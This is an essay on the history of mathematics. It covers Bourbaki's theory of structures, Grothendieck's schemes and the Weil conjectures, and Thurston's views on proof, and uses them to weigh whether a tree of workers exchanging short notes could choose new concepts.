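### The official definition of "structure"

Bourbaki's most ambitious definition was of mathematical structure. It starts with one or more sets and builds new ones by collecting either all ordered pairs of elements from two sets or all subsets of one set. A structure on the original sets is a member of some set built this way, and that member must satisfy chosen axioms.

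A multiplication on A, for example, amounts to a collection of triples (a, b, c) with ab = c, so it is a member of

P((A × A) × A).

If A contains only 0 and 1, there are 8 triples and therefore 256 collections of triples. Sixteen of these are multiplications, because each of the four pairs has exactly one product. Two of those satisfy the group axioms, addition modulo 2 and the same operation with 0 and 1 swapped. A topology on A is a collection of subsets, so it is a member of P(P(A)), which has 16 members here. Four of them are topologies.

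The definition gives a single account of isomorphism that covers groups, topological spaces and orderings. Suppose f matches the elements of A one to one with those of A′. Then f also carries each triple (a, b, c) to (f(a), f(b), f(c)) and each subset of A to a subset of A′. If it carries the structure on A exactly onto the structure on A′, it is an isomorphism. For instance, swapping 0 and 1 is an isomorphism between the two groups above.

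The members hardly used this apparatus after building it. In the algebra volume they remarked that their isomorphisms agreed with the general definition, but they didn't carry out the long, tedious check. Later in the same volume they treated the tensor, symmetric and exterior algebras one after another, with nearly the same arguments each time. A general theory of structure ought to have removed that repetition. Other mathematicians largely ignored the theory too. Corry counted more than 435 citations of the treatise between 1962 and 1966, and only three were to the chapter on structures, including one in an article on theoretical biology.

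The informal idea of structure, which van der Waerden had used without defining it, shaped the whole treatise and a great deal of later mathematics. The formal definition failed, as at least one member had expected. Jacques Dixmier thought the theory irrelevant and vetoed the chapter, but in 1956 he withdrew his veto at the last moment. According to the minutes, the group went ahead because it did not want to delay a chapter on which it had worked so hard.

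### Why the group did not adopt categories

By then there was a rival notion, the category, which consists of objects and maps between them, with a rule for composing maps. Groups form a category with the maps that respect multiplication, and topological spaces form one with the continuous maps. A functor takes the objects and maps of one category to those of another and respects composition. Samuel Eilenberg and Alexander Grothendieck both belonged to Bourbaki. Eilenberg had introduced the first of these notions with Mac Lane in 1942, and Grothendieck used them heavily.

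A structure in Bourbaki's sense determines the isomorphisms but not the other maps. A map f between groups must satisfy f(ab) = f(a)f(b), so it carries each triple (a, b, ab) in the first group to such a triple in the second. Continuity is a condition in the opposite direction, because for each open set in the target, the points that f sends into it must form an open set. An isomorphism works in both directions, so the difference doesn't matter there, but no single rule gives the right maps in general. In an undated memo that the group probably requested in 1951, Eilenberg wrote that structures and categories were in a kind of "competition". He had looked for a general definition of the maps with Mac Lane and Claude Chevalley, without much success. He advised that until somebody found such a definition, the group should leave functors for a later part of the treatise.

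Meanwhile, the members kept needing categories for ordinary work. An inductive limit combines a chain of objects, each mapped into the next, into a single object. For example, the integers lie inside the multiples of 1/10, which lie inside the multiples of 1/100, and so on, and the limit is the set of all finite decimals. The group wanted such limits first for topological vector spaces, then for sets with structure in general, and later for algebra. In 1956 Pierre Cartier showed that several of the group's results were special cases of a more general one. According to the minutes, this general result was easy to state well only in terms of categories and functors. According to a note from 1959, inductive limits belonged nowhere "except in Categories".

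People drafting separate chapters ran into the same gap, and comparing their drafts pointed to the concept that would fill it. This is a problem for the premise that no subquestion in the old vocabulary leads to a new concept, although category theory already existed, so the drafters only had to recognize it. At the 1956 congress, where the group sent the structures chapter to print, members agreed that categories were very important and planned a chapter on them, which never appeared.

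Corry thinks that adopting categories would probably have meant rewriting several finished chapters. The first six books were in a strict order and referred only to earlier material, so a change at the start could affect everything after it. The minutes for late 1957 fit this explanation well. They record that the group discussed a draft on categories by Cartan, found its point of view apparently incompatible with structures, and declined to give up structures without "very serious reasons".

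Foundations were also a difficulty. Bourbaki built everything from sets, but the collection of all groups is too large to be a set. Grothendieck proposed working inside universes, which are sets so large that the usual constructions never lead out of them. He first presented this idea within Bourbaki. Borel instead emphasizes the size of Grothendieck's plans. In March 1957 the members considered a draft on sheaves, which organize information attached to the parts of a space. Grothendieck objected that they should first lay proper foundations. About three months later he brought two drafts totalling 262 pages and warned that much more algebra was needed. Many members feared years of foundational work. A "sort of paralysis" followed until they agreed, a year later, to publish a summary of results on manifolds without the full foundations.

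Krömer gives most weight to personal reasons, above all Weil's opposition. The evidence for that opposition is suggestive but thin. In 1955 Jean-Pierre Serre wrote to Grothendieck that Grothendieck's paper on homological algebra had "converted" everyone at a congress, which Weil had not attended. Seven months later Serre predicted that Weil would be furious about a related advance in algebraic geometry. But Krömer concedes that there are very few explicit traces of Weil's view of categories. Weil had also announced his retirement from the group in 1956, although he still attended a congress in late 1957. His opposition can hardly be the whole explanation, because the group was still planning to write about categories in 1959.

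Grothendieck left at around the time the plan disappeared. *Lettre à N. Bourbaki* (Grothendieck, October 1960) opens by referring to a personal dispute. Serge Lang, writing about the departure, attributed it partly to the refusal of categories and universes and partly to the violence of the arguments. Grothendieck carried on rebuilding algebraic geometry outside the group. Bourbaki's chapter on homological algebra, finally published in 1980, still did not use categories.

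If rewriting was the main obstacle, the failure is only weak evidence against factored cognition, because a large tree of workers has plenty of labour. It could rewrite six books around a new first chapter and compare the results, whereas Bourbaki's members had careers to attend to and had to retire from the group at fifty.

### Many minds, each with the whole

Bourbaki shows that a group can choose the concepts together, at least for a treatise on basic mathematics. But its members did not divide the work the way factored cognition requires. The rules required everyone to take part in everything, and one of the group's mottoes was "the control of the specialists by the nonspecialists". A member might have to write the next draft on a subject he knew nothing about. Dieudonné believed that without this obligation he would not have done a quarter of the mathematics he did. A worker who starts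 each task afresh cannot build up knowledge from one task to the next in this way.

The group avoided dividing up the work partly on principle. In a 1961 lecture, Weil said that good organization would no doubt have meant assigning each person a topic or a chapter, but that the idea had never occurred to them. He thought that any attempt to organize would have produced "a treatise like any other". Borel recalls general agreement that Weil had the entire plan in mind almost from the start, so a defender of the one-mind argument could say that the committee mostly corrected and filled in his plan.

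The same history also supports a more favourable view of delegation. Each draft passed from one writer to another with written instructions, much as notes pass through a tree of workers, and the process converged even though the members couldn't explain why. Filters solved a narrow problem, how to describe convergence without sequences, which a member could explain to a colleague in one sentence. The members' broad knowledge and individual vetoes did not prevent the group's worst choice, which was to print a theory of structure that almost nobody used while the people drafting particular chapters were correctly reporting that they needed something else.

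The strongest case for dividing the work is a volume on root systems, which are finite sets of vectors that certain reflections map to themselves. The member who wrote the first draft apologized for offering the group 70 pages on such a technical subject. The next draft had about 130, and one member complained that the group was spending too much time on a minor topic. The published version had 288 pages and became one of Bourbaki's most successful books. Borel says that about seven members worked on it very actively and that none of them could have written it alone. Some were specialists and others had neighbouring interests, and they looked at the subject from different angles. This was closer to a division of labour than the group's rules allowed. But root systems were already a familiar concept, and each of the seven had spent years learning the mathematics around them.

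## Grothendieck's schemes and the "rising sea" method

Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he continued after leaving Bourbaki, is the strongest evidence that choosing concepts takes one mind. Algebraic geometry is the study of the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Between about 1956 and 1970, Grothendieck rewrote it around a few very general definitions, and a school of mathematicians worked with them.

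All four premises look plausible here. The Weil conjectures seemed to need concepts that nobody had. The definition that did most to supply them broke a principle that specialists wanted to keep, so it's hard to imagine a specialist asking for it. Its benefits became clear only after mathematicians had rewritten much of the field in its terms. Grothendieck alone decided what the main definitions should be.

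Grothendieck described his method in *Récoltes et Semailles* (Reaping and Sowing), a long memoir from the 1980s. He compared a theorem to a nut. One way to open it is to strike the shell hard with a chisel, in one place after another, until it cracks. He preferred to soak the nut for weeks or months, until it opens under the pressure of a hand. He also compared the theorem to hard ground and the theory to a sea that rises until it surrounds the ground, so quietly that nothing seems to happen. The philosopher Colin McLarty translates these passages in *The Rising Sea* (2003) and quotes Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne, who described a typical Grothendieck proof as a long series of trivial steps that somehow ends in a highly non-trivial theorem.

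A tree of workers handles a series of trivial steps well. If the method succeeds, the difficulty moves from the proof to the definitions that make each step trivial, so the argument that this work needs a single mind depends on how Grothendieck found those definitions.

### Adding structure and dropping assumptions

McLarty (2022), in *Abstract Generality, Simplicity, Forgetting, and Discovery*, distinguishes two ways of generalizing. One of them, articulating generalization, replaces one kind of structure with a more complicated and flexible kind. McLarty's example is Bernhard Riemann's curved spaces, now called manifolds, whose definition starts from ordinary coordinate space and adds rules for fitting many local coordinate systems together.

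A unifying generalization only drops assumptions. Suppose we want to prove that an equilateral triangle ABC has three equal angles. Since AB = AC, we can turn the triangle over so that AB and AC change places. The angle at B then lies where the angle at C was, so the two are equal. This proof doesn't use the length of BC, so it holds for every triangle with two equal sides. The more general theorem is also the quickest way to prove the original one.

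In the 1920s Emmy Noether did this on a large scale. Mathematicians had separate theories of factorization for systems of numbers and for polynomials. She assumed only the rules for addition and multiplication and a few general conditions, and got shorter proofs that covered both.

A worker with no special insight could attempt a unifying generalization by asking, for each assumption in a proof, whether any step uses it. This question is in the old vocabulary but leads to a new concept, much as Philipp Seidel's search for the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof did. McLarty's main example of a unifying generalization is Grothendieck's definition of a scheme, which is a harder case than the triangle because Grothendieck dropped an assumption that most people thought they needed.

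### From curves to prime ideals

Take the curve y² = x³ − x. A function on this curve is a polynomial in x and y, but different polynomials can give the same function. For example, x⁴ and xy² + x² agree everywhere on the curve, because their difference is −x(y² − x³ + x), and the part in brackets is zero there. We can add, subtract and multiply these functions by the usual rules, so they form a ring. The integers form another ring, called Z.

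The ring of functions determines the points of the curve. The functions that are zero at a given point form an ideal, which means that the sum of two members is a member, and so is the product of a member and any function in the ring. The ideal is also prime, meaning that it doesn't contain 1, and whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the factors.

Grothendieck applied this to every ring in which ab = ba. The spectrum of such a ring R, written Spec(R), has one point for each prime ideal. Each element of R acts as a function on these points, and we find its value at a prime ideal P by treating everything in P as zero. The closed sets are the sets of points where some chosen elements of R are all zero. We build a scheme by gluing spectra together, along with their functions.

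The prime ideals of Z are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 5 and so on, and the ideal that contains only 0. So Spec(Z) has a point for each prime number and one extra point. The value of 12 at the point 5 is its remainder on division by 5, which is 2. Its value is 0 at the points 2 and 3, and since 12 = 2² × 3, it has a double zero at 2, just as the polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 4) has a double zero at 1. At the extra point, the value of 12 is the fraction 12/1. Finding a whole number with remainders 1, 2 and 3 on division by 2, 3 and 5 (23 is one) is like finding a polynomial with given values at three points.

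An equation with whole-number coefficients also gives a single scheme in place of many separate curves. McLarty's example is x² + y² = 3. It has no whole-number solutions, but x = y = 3 solves it modulo 5, since 9 + 9 − 3 = 15. The scheme comes from the ring of polynomials in x and y with whole-number coefficients, with x² + y² − 3 counted as zero, and it has a map to Spec(Z). The curve modulo 5 lies above the point 5, the curve modulo 7 lies above the point 7, and the curve over the fractions lies above the extra point. Grothendieck called this combination a "magical fan".

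### A line that touches a parabola

The line y = 0 is tangent to the parabola y = x² at the origin. The line y = 1 meets the parabola at x = 1 and x = −1, and as we lower the line to y = 0, these two points approach each other and merge. In that sense the line y = 0 still meets the parabola twice, but the set of common points contains only the origin. The vertical line x = 0 is not tangent to the parabola, but it meets the parabola in the same set of points.

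As schemes, they differ. Let k be the number system for the coefficients, such as the complex numbers. On the intersection of the parabola with y = 0, both y and y − x² count as zero, so x² does too. What remains is the ring k[x]/(x²), whose elements have the form a + bx and multiply by the rule

(a + bx)(c + dx) = ac + (ad + bc)x.

An element is given by two numbers, a and b, just as a function on two separate points is given by its value at each, so the ring records the double contact. For the vertical line x = 0, both x and y become zero and the ring is k, where an element is a single number.

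The ring k[x]/(x²) has only one prime ideal, because every prime ideal contains x² = 0 and so must contain x. The corresponding space has a single point, where a + bx has value a and slope b. For example, the polynomial 5 + 3x + 7x² becomes 5 + 3x, which gives its value and slope at 0. The function x has the value 0 at the space's only point, but it isn't the zero function.

Classical geometers could treat two functions on a curve as the same if they had equal values at every point or if the curve's equation divided their difference, because in their setting the two tests agreed. Most people who wanted to extend geometry to arithmetic tried to preserve this agreement by looking for ever larger classes of suitable rings. But over the integers, the tests disagree for the curve y² = x³ − x. Its only integer solutions are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the function y equals 0 at every such point,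 but y² − x³ + x does not divide y. Grothendieck kept the divisibility test and gave up the idea that values determine a function. David Mumford, who wrote well-known lecture notes on schemes, called this the "most scandalous" aspect of schemes.

This is good evidence that a concept's value shows mainly in its effects across a field. A worker who had an hour to judge Spec(k[x]/(x²)) might well report, correctly, that it breaks a basic principle about functions, and a tree that relied on such reports could easily reject the definition. As Deligne put it, letting every ring define a scheme admits bizarre schemes, but it also gives a category of schemes with nice properties. For instance, a single operation turns a curve over the real numbers into the same curve over the complex numbers, and also picks out part of a family of curves.

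A different worker might have approved the definition, though. The line and the parabola are both ordinary curves, and only their intersection has the strange ring, k[x]/(x²). If she had tried to define intersections so that two spaces always meet in a space that records double contact, she would have needed that ring. Whether the tree adopted schemes would then depend on how it weighed two correct reports.

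### A definition that was in the air

Grothendieck was not the first to think of using all the prime ideals of a ring, and Jean-Pierre Serre told McLarty that no one invented schemes. Before the Second World War, Wolfgang Krull, an associate of Noether's, gave a lecture in Paris in which he treated the prime ideals of any ring as points. The audience laughed, and he dropped the idea. In the 1950s André Martineau remarked to Serre that Serre's arguments about varieties (the shapes that polynomial equations define) worked for any commutative ring if one used all its prime ideals. Pierre Cartier then proposed a definition equivalent to Grothendieck's, but he kept to a narrower setting in his thesis to avoid long preliminaries.

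So people had reached this definition by asking what their existing proofs required, which makes it a poor example for the claim that no earlier subquestion leads to a new concept. According to Serre, Grothendieck was original in believing that the definition would work in complete generality. Serre himself thought that the rings ought to meet at least some conditions. Acting on his belief, Grothendieck set out to turn an 80-page paper by Serre into about 1,000 pages of general theory.

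It is hard to know what the belief rested on. Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant* gathers recollections from people who worked with Grothendieck. Nicholas Katz said that this approach leads less gifted mathematicians to sterile generalities, and that Grothendieck "somehow knew what general things to think about". Mumford said that Grothendieck never really worked on examples. In a well-known story, someone suggested taking an actual prime number and Grothendieck proposed 57, which is not prime (3 × 19).

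If these recollections are accurate, Grothendieck's judgement is difficult to divide among workers. The obvious way for them to evaluate a definition is to try it on many small cases and compare the results, which he apparently did not do. But the people Jackson interviewed already knew that his choices had succeeded. Nobody kept a comparable record of other mathematicians who were just as confident about general theories that led nowhere.

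### Counting solutions in finite fields

From early on, the theory had a target in the conjectures André Weil published in 1949 about the number of solutions of equations in finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which we can divide by anything except zero, such as the remainders modulo a prime. For every positive integer n, a field with q elements extends to exactly one field with qⁿ elements, up to renaming its elements. Weil asked how the number of solutions in these fields grows with n.

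The simplest case is the projective line. Its points are ratios a : b, where a and b are not both zero and multiplying both by the same nonzero number doesn't change the ratio. The field with qⁿ elements has q²ⁿ − 1 suitable pairs, and each ratio comes from qⁿ − 1 of them. The number of points is therefore

Nₙ = (q²ⁿ − 1)/(qⁿ − 1) = qⁿ + 1.

Over the complex numbers, the same ratios form a sphere. A sphere is in one piece, every loop on it can shrink to a point, and it encloses one cavity. Its Betti numbers, which count the independent holes of each dimension, are therefore 1, 0 and 1. The terms 1 and qⁿ in the count correspond to the piece and the cavity.

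Weil combined all the counts into one series, called the zeta function of the equations:

Z(t) = exp(N₁t + N₂t²/2 + N₃t³/3 + …).

For the projective line it comes to 1/((1 − t)(1 − qt)).

For a less trivial case, take y² = x³ − x over the field with 5 elements. When x is 0, 1 or 4, the right-hand side is 0, so y must be 0. When x = 2 it is 1, so y is 1 or 4, and when x = 3 it is 4, so y is 2 or 3. That makes seven solutions, and with one point at infinity N₁ = 8. Over the complex numbers the curve is a doughnut-shaped surface, with Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. For a curve of this kind,

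Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ,

where α and β have size √5 and their product is 5. Since N₁ is 8, α + β must be −2, so the two numbers are −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i. Then N₂ = 26 + 6 = 32 and N₃ = 126 − 22 = 104. Counting eight points by hand is enough to determine the count over every larger field.

Weil had proved his conjectures for curves. For smooth shapes of any dimension, he conjectured that Z(t) is a quotient of two polynomials and has a symmetry like the rule αβ = 5. Each hole of dimension k in the complex version should contribute one number like α, of size q^(k/2). The claim about sizes is called the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields.

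Weil also saw how a proof might go. The map that raises every coordinate to the power q leaves a point fixed exactly when its coordinates lie in the field with q elements. Repeating the map n times fixes exactly the points over the field with qⁿ elements. Counting solutions is therefore counting fixed points, for which topologists have a formula due to Solomon Lefschetz. If F is a map from a suitable space to itself, the number of fixed points is

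N = tr(F on H⁰) − tr(F on H¹) + tr(F on H²) − …

Here Hᵏ is the kth cohomology of the space, a vector space whose dimension is the kth Betti number. The trace tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, the factors by which F stretches Hᵏ. In the example with 5 elements, the three traces are 1, α + β and 5.

McLarty notes that with such a formula, parts of the conjectures become linear algebra so easy that Serge Lang's textbook sets it as exercises. But nobody had a cohomology to use in the formula. Points over a finite field don't form a continuous surface, so they have no loops or cavities in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians knew they needed a new concept and what it had to do, which is close to having a subquestion: "Find a cohomology for these spaces that satisfies Lefschetz's formula."

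### The search for a cohomology

Serre took up the problem around 1953 and soon interested Grothendieck in it. In 1955 Serre brought sheaves into algebraic geometry, where they record which functions exist on each open part of a space. For example, 1/x is a function on the line without 0 but not on the whole line. Serre's sheaves gave a cohomology that became a standard tool. But its coefficients lie in a system where p counts as zero, so it can count fixed points only modulo p. The projective line over the field with 5 elements has 6 points, and this cohomology could show only that the number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

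Grothendieck's next contribution came out of a course he wanted to teach in Kansas in 1955. The obvious source was a forthcoming book by Henri Cartan and Samuel Eilenberg, but according to Schneps, in *The Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence*, he couldn't get a copy and had to work everything out for himself. Topologists had a cohomology for spaces and algebraists had one for groups, and the two obeyed similar rules but rested on different constructions. Grothendieck noticed that the proof that the algebraic construction always works used only a few properties, and he made these into axioms for a kind of abelian category. Sheaves on any space satisfy them too. He published this work in 1957 in the *Tôhoku Mathematical Journal*, and mathematicians still call the paper "Tôhoku".

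It replaced a few pages of definitions with 102 pages of category theory, which many people thought completely disproportionate. But anyone who specified a suitable category of sheaves would then get a cohomology automatically. The problem Weil had left was now to find the right sheaves. Others were close to this idea. David Buchsbaum had independently published similar axioms, and Serre wrote to Grothendieck in March 1955 that the interesting part was showing which properties of the topologists' sheaves the theory needed.

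Serre came close to finding the missing kind of sheaf. In the topology that algebraic geometers used, an open part of a curve leaves out only finitely many points, which makes it too large to reveal any holes. For example, on a small disc in the complex plane that avoids 0, we can choose a square root of x continuously. We can't do this on any open part of the line in the algebraic topology, because no quotient of polynomials squares to x. In 1958 Serre let a second curve that maps to the first serve as an open set. If the second curve has coordinate u and the map sends u to x = u², then u is a square root of x on that curve.

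With covers like this, Serre obtained the first cohomology groups that Weil's strategy required. Grothendieck, who was in the audience when Serre presented them, immediately told him that the idea would give the cohomology in every dimension. Serre was "absolutely unconvinced", because he felt he had forced the first groups to come out right, but Grothendieck persuaded him within months.

Grothendieck and Michael Artin developed the idea into étale cohomology. An étale map is the algebraic counterpart of a map that matches small regions one to one, and the theory uses such maps where a topologist would use open sets. By April 1963 Grothendieck could prove that Z(t) is a quotient of polynomials with the degrees Weil had predicted, and he probably had a proof of the symmetry by the end of 1966. Deligne proved the remaining part of the conjectures, about the sizes of the numbers, in a paper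 published in 1974.

Grothendieck wrote that Serre was at the origin of most of his ideas between 1955 and 1970, and McLarty counts every major step towards the Weil conjectures among them. Serre supplied the sheaves and the covers, and Grothendieck saw how far each would extend. If the concepts needed one person who held the whole field in mind, it isn't obvious who that was. However, both men were experts, as were Fréchet and Weierstrass.

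### What Grothendieck delegated

Once the main definitions were in place, Grothendieck delegated a lot of work. In 1958 he started sending masses of rough notes to Jean Dieudonné, who wrote the final text of their treatise, *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (EGA). They published four of the thirteen chapters they planned. From 1960 he also ran a seminar, the *Séminaire de géométrie algébrique* (SGA), at the IHÉS, a new research institute near Paris. The seminar's written versions fill thousands more pages.

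Luc Illusie, who attended the seminar from 1964, recalls in *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School* (Illusie, Bloch and Drinfeld) that it met on Tuesdays for an hour and a half, followed by tea. The Big Questions' *the generalist* (2014) says it met ten hours a day, five days a week, but acknowledges that this is hearsay. Grothendieck gave most of the talks himself, usually from prepared notes, and others helped turn the material into chapters. Jean-Louis Verdier worked with him on the general theory for the fourth seminar, SGA 4, while Artin and Deligne wrote much of its account of étale cohomology. Illusie edited SGA 5. Even Grothendieck's most famous early theorem, a generalization of the Riemann-Roch theorem, first appeared in a proof that Serre and Armand Borel wrote up in 1958.

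The writing, the checking and many of the proofs could therefore be divided among several people, but Grothendieck chose the definitions, the level of generality and the order of presentation himself. He wouldn't write up a result until the treatment of the whole theory had reached the place where he thought it belonged. He also took great care over names, which he regarded as part of discovering a concept. Mazur (2016), in *Thinking about Grothendieck*, recalls that his mathematical conversations with Grothendieck were almost entirely about viewpoint rather than specifics. When Illusie brought Grothendieck a problem stated in terms of bundles, a kind of family of vector spaces, Grothendieck advised him to use sheaves instead.

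This looks like the division of labor between a designer who chooses the interface and workers who then prove things about it. Yet Grothendieck also delegated the search for a concept at least once. In 1963 he wanted to extend a formula for the Euler characteristic of a curve (the alternating sum of its Betti numbers). He knew what properties the correction terms should have, but not how to define them. He wrote to Serre, who recognized within days that an existing construction, the Swan representation, supplied them.

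Serre could find the definition from someone else's list of required properties because he already knew the construction. A tree with a searchable record of known constructions might do the same. Such a list is a promising way to ask for a concept that already exists under another name.

The approach failed for a larger concept. Étale cohomology gives a separate theory for each prime ℓ other than p, and these theories agree surprisingly well. In 1964 Grothendieck suggested that they all come from a common source, which he called a motive. He could describe how motives should behave but couldn't define the category they should form. The following year he sent Serre the "standard conjectures", statements about subvarieties whose proof would have given him a usable definition and settled the rest of Weil's conjectures. He ended the letter by asking Serre for a way to deform a subvariety and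 push it to infinity, since he had no ideas himself. That was a well-posed subquestion, but the standard conjectures were still open decades later, when Schneps reviewed the letters.

Grothendieck resigned from the IHÉS in 1970 and soon withdrew from the mathematical world. Schneps writes that Grothendieck's programme suffered because basically nobody, except perhaps Deligne, understood it as a whole and could see how to continue it. The people who had written the chapters were still there, with thousands of pages of notes, but that was apparently not enough. This is probably the best historical evidence for the premise that one person must understand the whole field.

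The evidence is weaker than it first seems, because the programme had met its main obstacle in 1965, while Grothendieck was still working on it every night. Others also successfully continued parts of it, and McLarty connects Vladimir Voevodsky's 2002 Fields Medal with this work. Relying on one mind also had drawbacks. David Ruelle, a colleague at the IHÉS, told Jackson that after ten years Grothendieck was on level 0 of a building that had to be ten levels high, and that at some age one realizes one will never finish.

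### Proofs that did not follow the plan

In November 1959 Serre reported that Bernard Dwork had proved that Z(t) is always a quotient of polynomials. Dwork's proof, published in 1960, used neither schemes nor any cohomology. A series is a quotient of polynomials exactly when certain determinants, calculated from its coefficients, are zero from some point on. The coefficients of Z(t) are whole numbers, so the determinants are too. Dwork showed, in effect, that these determinants are eventually divisible by a power of p larger than their size, so they must be zero.

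Dwork had therefore proved one of the conjectures directly, four years before Grothendieck's method reached it, and his result also covered shapes with sharp corners. His proof counts against the claim that the conjectures were out of reach without new concepts, but only for that one. Dwork's theorem doesn't explain the connection with Betti numbers or give the sizes of the numbers like α. (Sergei Stepanov began an elementary method for the sizes in the case of curves in 1969.) Schneps finds no sign that Dwork's theorem changed Grothendieck's plans.

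Deligne's proof of the remaining conjecture is more awkward for the ideal of the rising sea. Grothendieck expected the sizes to follow from his standard conjectures. Deligne went around them. One of his steps, in simplified form, starts from a bound that is slightly too weak. Suppose that for every shape of dimension d, each number α from its middle cohomology satisfies

|α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/2).

The product of k copies of the shape has dimension kd, and αᵏ is one of its numbers. Applying the bound to the product gives |α|ᵏ ≤ q^(kd/2 + 1/2), and taking kth roots gives

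|α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)).

This holds for every k, so |α| is at most q^(d/2). Grothendieck had proved a symmetry that pairs α with qᵈ/α. The same bound applies to qᵈ/α, so |α| is exactly q^(d/2).

A worker could check this step in a few minutes, but getting the weak bound was much harder. Deligne studied how the cohomology of slices of the shape varies as the slice moves, and he adapted a method that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 for modular forms, which belong to a different part of number theory. All of this work relies on étale cohomology, so Deligne needed Grothendieck's concepts. But Grothendieck did not foresee how they would settle the problem, and he later bitterly criticized Deligne's method.

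Serre raised a broader doubt in a letter of 1986. He accepted that dissolving problems in a rising tide of general theory had worked for algebraic geometry, but thought it "not so clear" that this worked for number theory. He asked whether Grothendieck had stopped his work around 1970 because he realized that number theory needed a different style, one he disliked. Grothendieck replied by pointing to a passage in his memoir about the spiritual stagnation caused by giving twenty years to mathematics alone. After reading the memoir, Schneps finds it impossible to believe that Grothendieck thought his methods had reached a dead end.

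Number theorists have still relied heavily on Grothendieck's theory. Scharlau, in *Who Is Alexander Grothendieck?*, credits the rebuilding of algebraic geometry with making possible Gerd Faltings's proof of the Mordell conjecture and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Mordell conjecture states that every equation in a large class has only finitely many solutions in fractions. Faltings and Wiles both combined Grothendieck's concepts with long arguments specific to the problem, much as Deligne had.

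## Thurston on proof as the transmission of understanding

Grothendieck's colleagues apparently needed more than written notes to carry on his programme without him. William Thurston, who proposed the geometrization conjecture, held a view that would help explain such difficulties. He thought that mathematicians keep much of their working knowledge in their heads and pass it on in conversation, and that papers record only part of it. If he was right, a tree of workers who exchange short notes could lose something important each time one worker passes an answer to the next.

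### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

Thurston was replying to criticism in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), where Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn divided mathematical work into two stages. In the first, people develop intuitions, make conjectures and sketch arguments. Jaffe and Quinn called this theoretical mathematics, by analogy with theoretical physics. In the second, people find proofs, which correct the speculation and make it reliable, as experiments do in physics. Physicists had divided these jobs between theorists and experimenters, but most mathematicians still did both.

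Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation but thought it did harm when people presented it as established. Speculation goes astray if proofs don't correct it, and other mathematicians can't tell which parts to rely on. Students copy it without first learning the discipline behind it. And once someone has claimed full credit for a theorem, there is little reward for working out the proof, so people avoid the area. Jaffe and Quinn proposed labeling speculative work clearly, with "conjecture" in place of "theorem" and "predict" in place of "show", and reserving much of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. One of their examples was Thurston, who had claimed to have proved his conjecture for a large class of spaces, the Haken manifolds, but had never published the full proof.

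Such labels would help a tree of workers, since each needs to know whether she can rely on the statements she receives. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah and colleagues, 1994), the historian Jeremy Gray made the related point that people far from the main research centres don't know how heavily experts discount certain claims. A worker who sees only her own question is in a similar position. Michael Atiyah, in the same collection, feared that Jaffe and Quinn's attitude would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age", because new ideas are often dubious at first.

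Participants in the debate also discussed the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that mathematicians had deliberately divided up. These groups are to finite groups rather like what primes are to whole numbers, and the proof fills an estimated 15,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein developed a programme for it and divided the work among an informal team. Jaffe and Quinn counted this as a success. Morris Hirsch had heard that some of the pieces were never finished, and he asked whether any expert claimed to have checked the whole proof. Saunders Mac Lane accepted that a small part was still unpublished, but he thought the classification owed more to several people's insights than to organization. He argued that Gorenstein could hand out the work because others had already supplied many of the ideas.

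### What papers leave out

Thurston's reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), starts with the question of how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He avoided asking how they prove theorems because that question assumes that progress consists of theorems. The common picture, in which mathematicians begin with definitions and axioms and look for proofs of important statements, doesn't explain where the questions come from.

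His main example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. A student can get this from the rule that the derivative of x² is 2x. She can also increase x from 3 by a small amount h. Then x² increases by 6h + h², and dividing by h gives 6 + h, which approaches 6 as h shrinks. The number 6 is also the slope of the tangent to the curve at x = 3, and the speed after three seconds of something that travels t² metres in t seconds. If we magnify the curve around x = 3, it looks more and more like a straight line of slope 6. And 9 + 6h is the best linear approximation to (3 + h)² for small h.

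Thurston listed seven ways of thinking about the derivative, then skipped to a thirty-seventh that only someone with advanced training in geometry would recognize. He stressed that these are ways of thinking, not different logical definitions. The differences tend to disappear when people write the concept down formally. He remembered meeting each one as something new and working hard to reconcile it with the others.

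These differences matter when somebody has to extend the concept. A rectangle with sides 2 and 3 has area 6. If the sides grow by h and k, the area becomes

(2 + h)(3 + k) = 6 + 3h + 2k + hk.

A worker who thinks of the derivative as a ratio is stuck here, because she can't divide the change in area by the pair (h, k). But the area still has a best linear approximation, 6 + 3h + 2k, so a worker who thinks of the derivative as the best linear approximation already has a definition for functions of several variables. For functions of one variable the two ideas are logically equivalent, and their formal statements don't show which one will generalize.

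Thurston also observed that one specialist can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, while an audience from the same subfield needs an hour's talk. The written version takes 15 or 20 pages, which the same people need hours or days to read. In conversation people draw and gesture, and the listener can ask about whatever she doesn't follow. A specialist who reads a paper looks for ideas that the text only implies, and Thurston often felt it would be easier to write out the formal part himself than to work out what was written. A paper's formulas explain little to outsiders and may mislead them.

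As a student, Thurston was suspicious of results that people used without proof. People could explain these results when he asked, though some had no written source. Experts also knew that certain published theorems were false. He concluded that the documents supported the community's knowledge but "were not really primary". A worker with only the published record would have missed the unwritten results and trusted the false theorems. With a library of machine-checked proofs, she could avoid the false theorems but would still lack the unwritten results.

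### Foliations and geometrization

Thurston's first subject was foliations, which fill a space with layers like the pages of a book. He proved results faster than he could write them up. One of them gave a condition that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

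Thurston didn't think the interesting questions had run out. The subject was young, and his papers relied on background that readers did not share. They also included cryptic hints, such as the remark that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and to have theorems left to prove. By 1993 he thought few mathematicians understood anything close to what people had known about foliations when he wrote those papers, even though the theorems were still in the journals.

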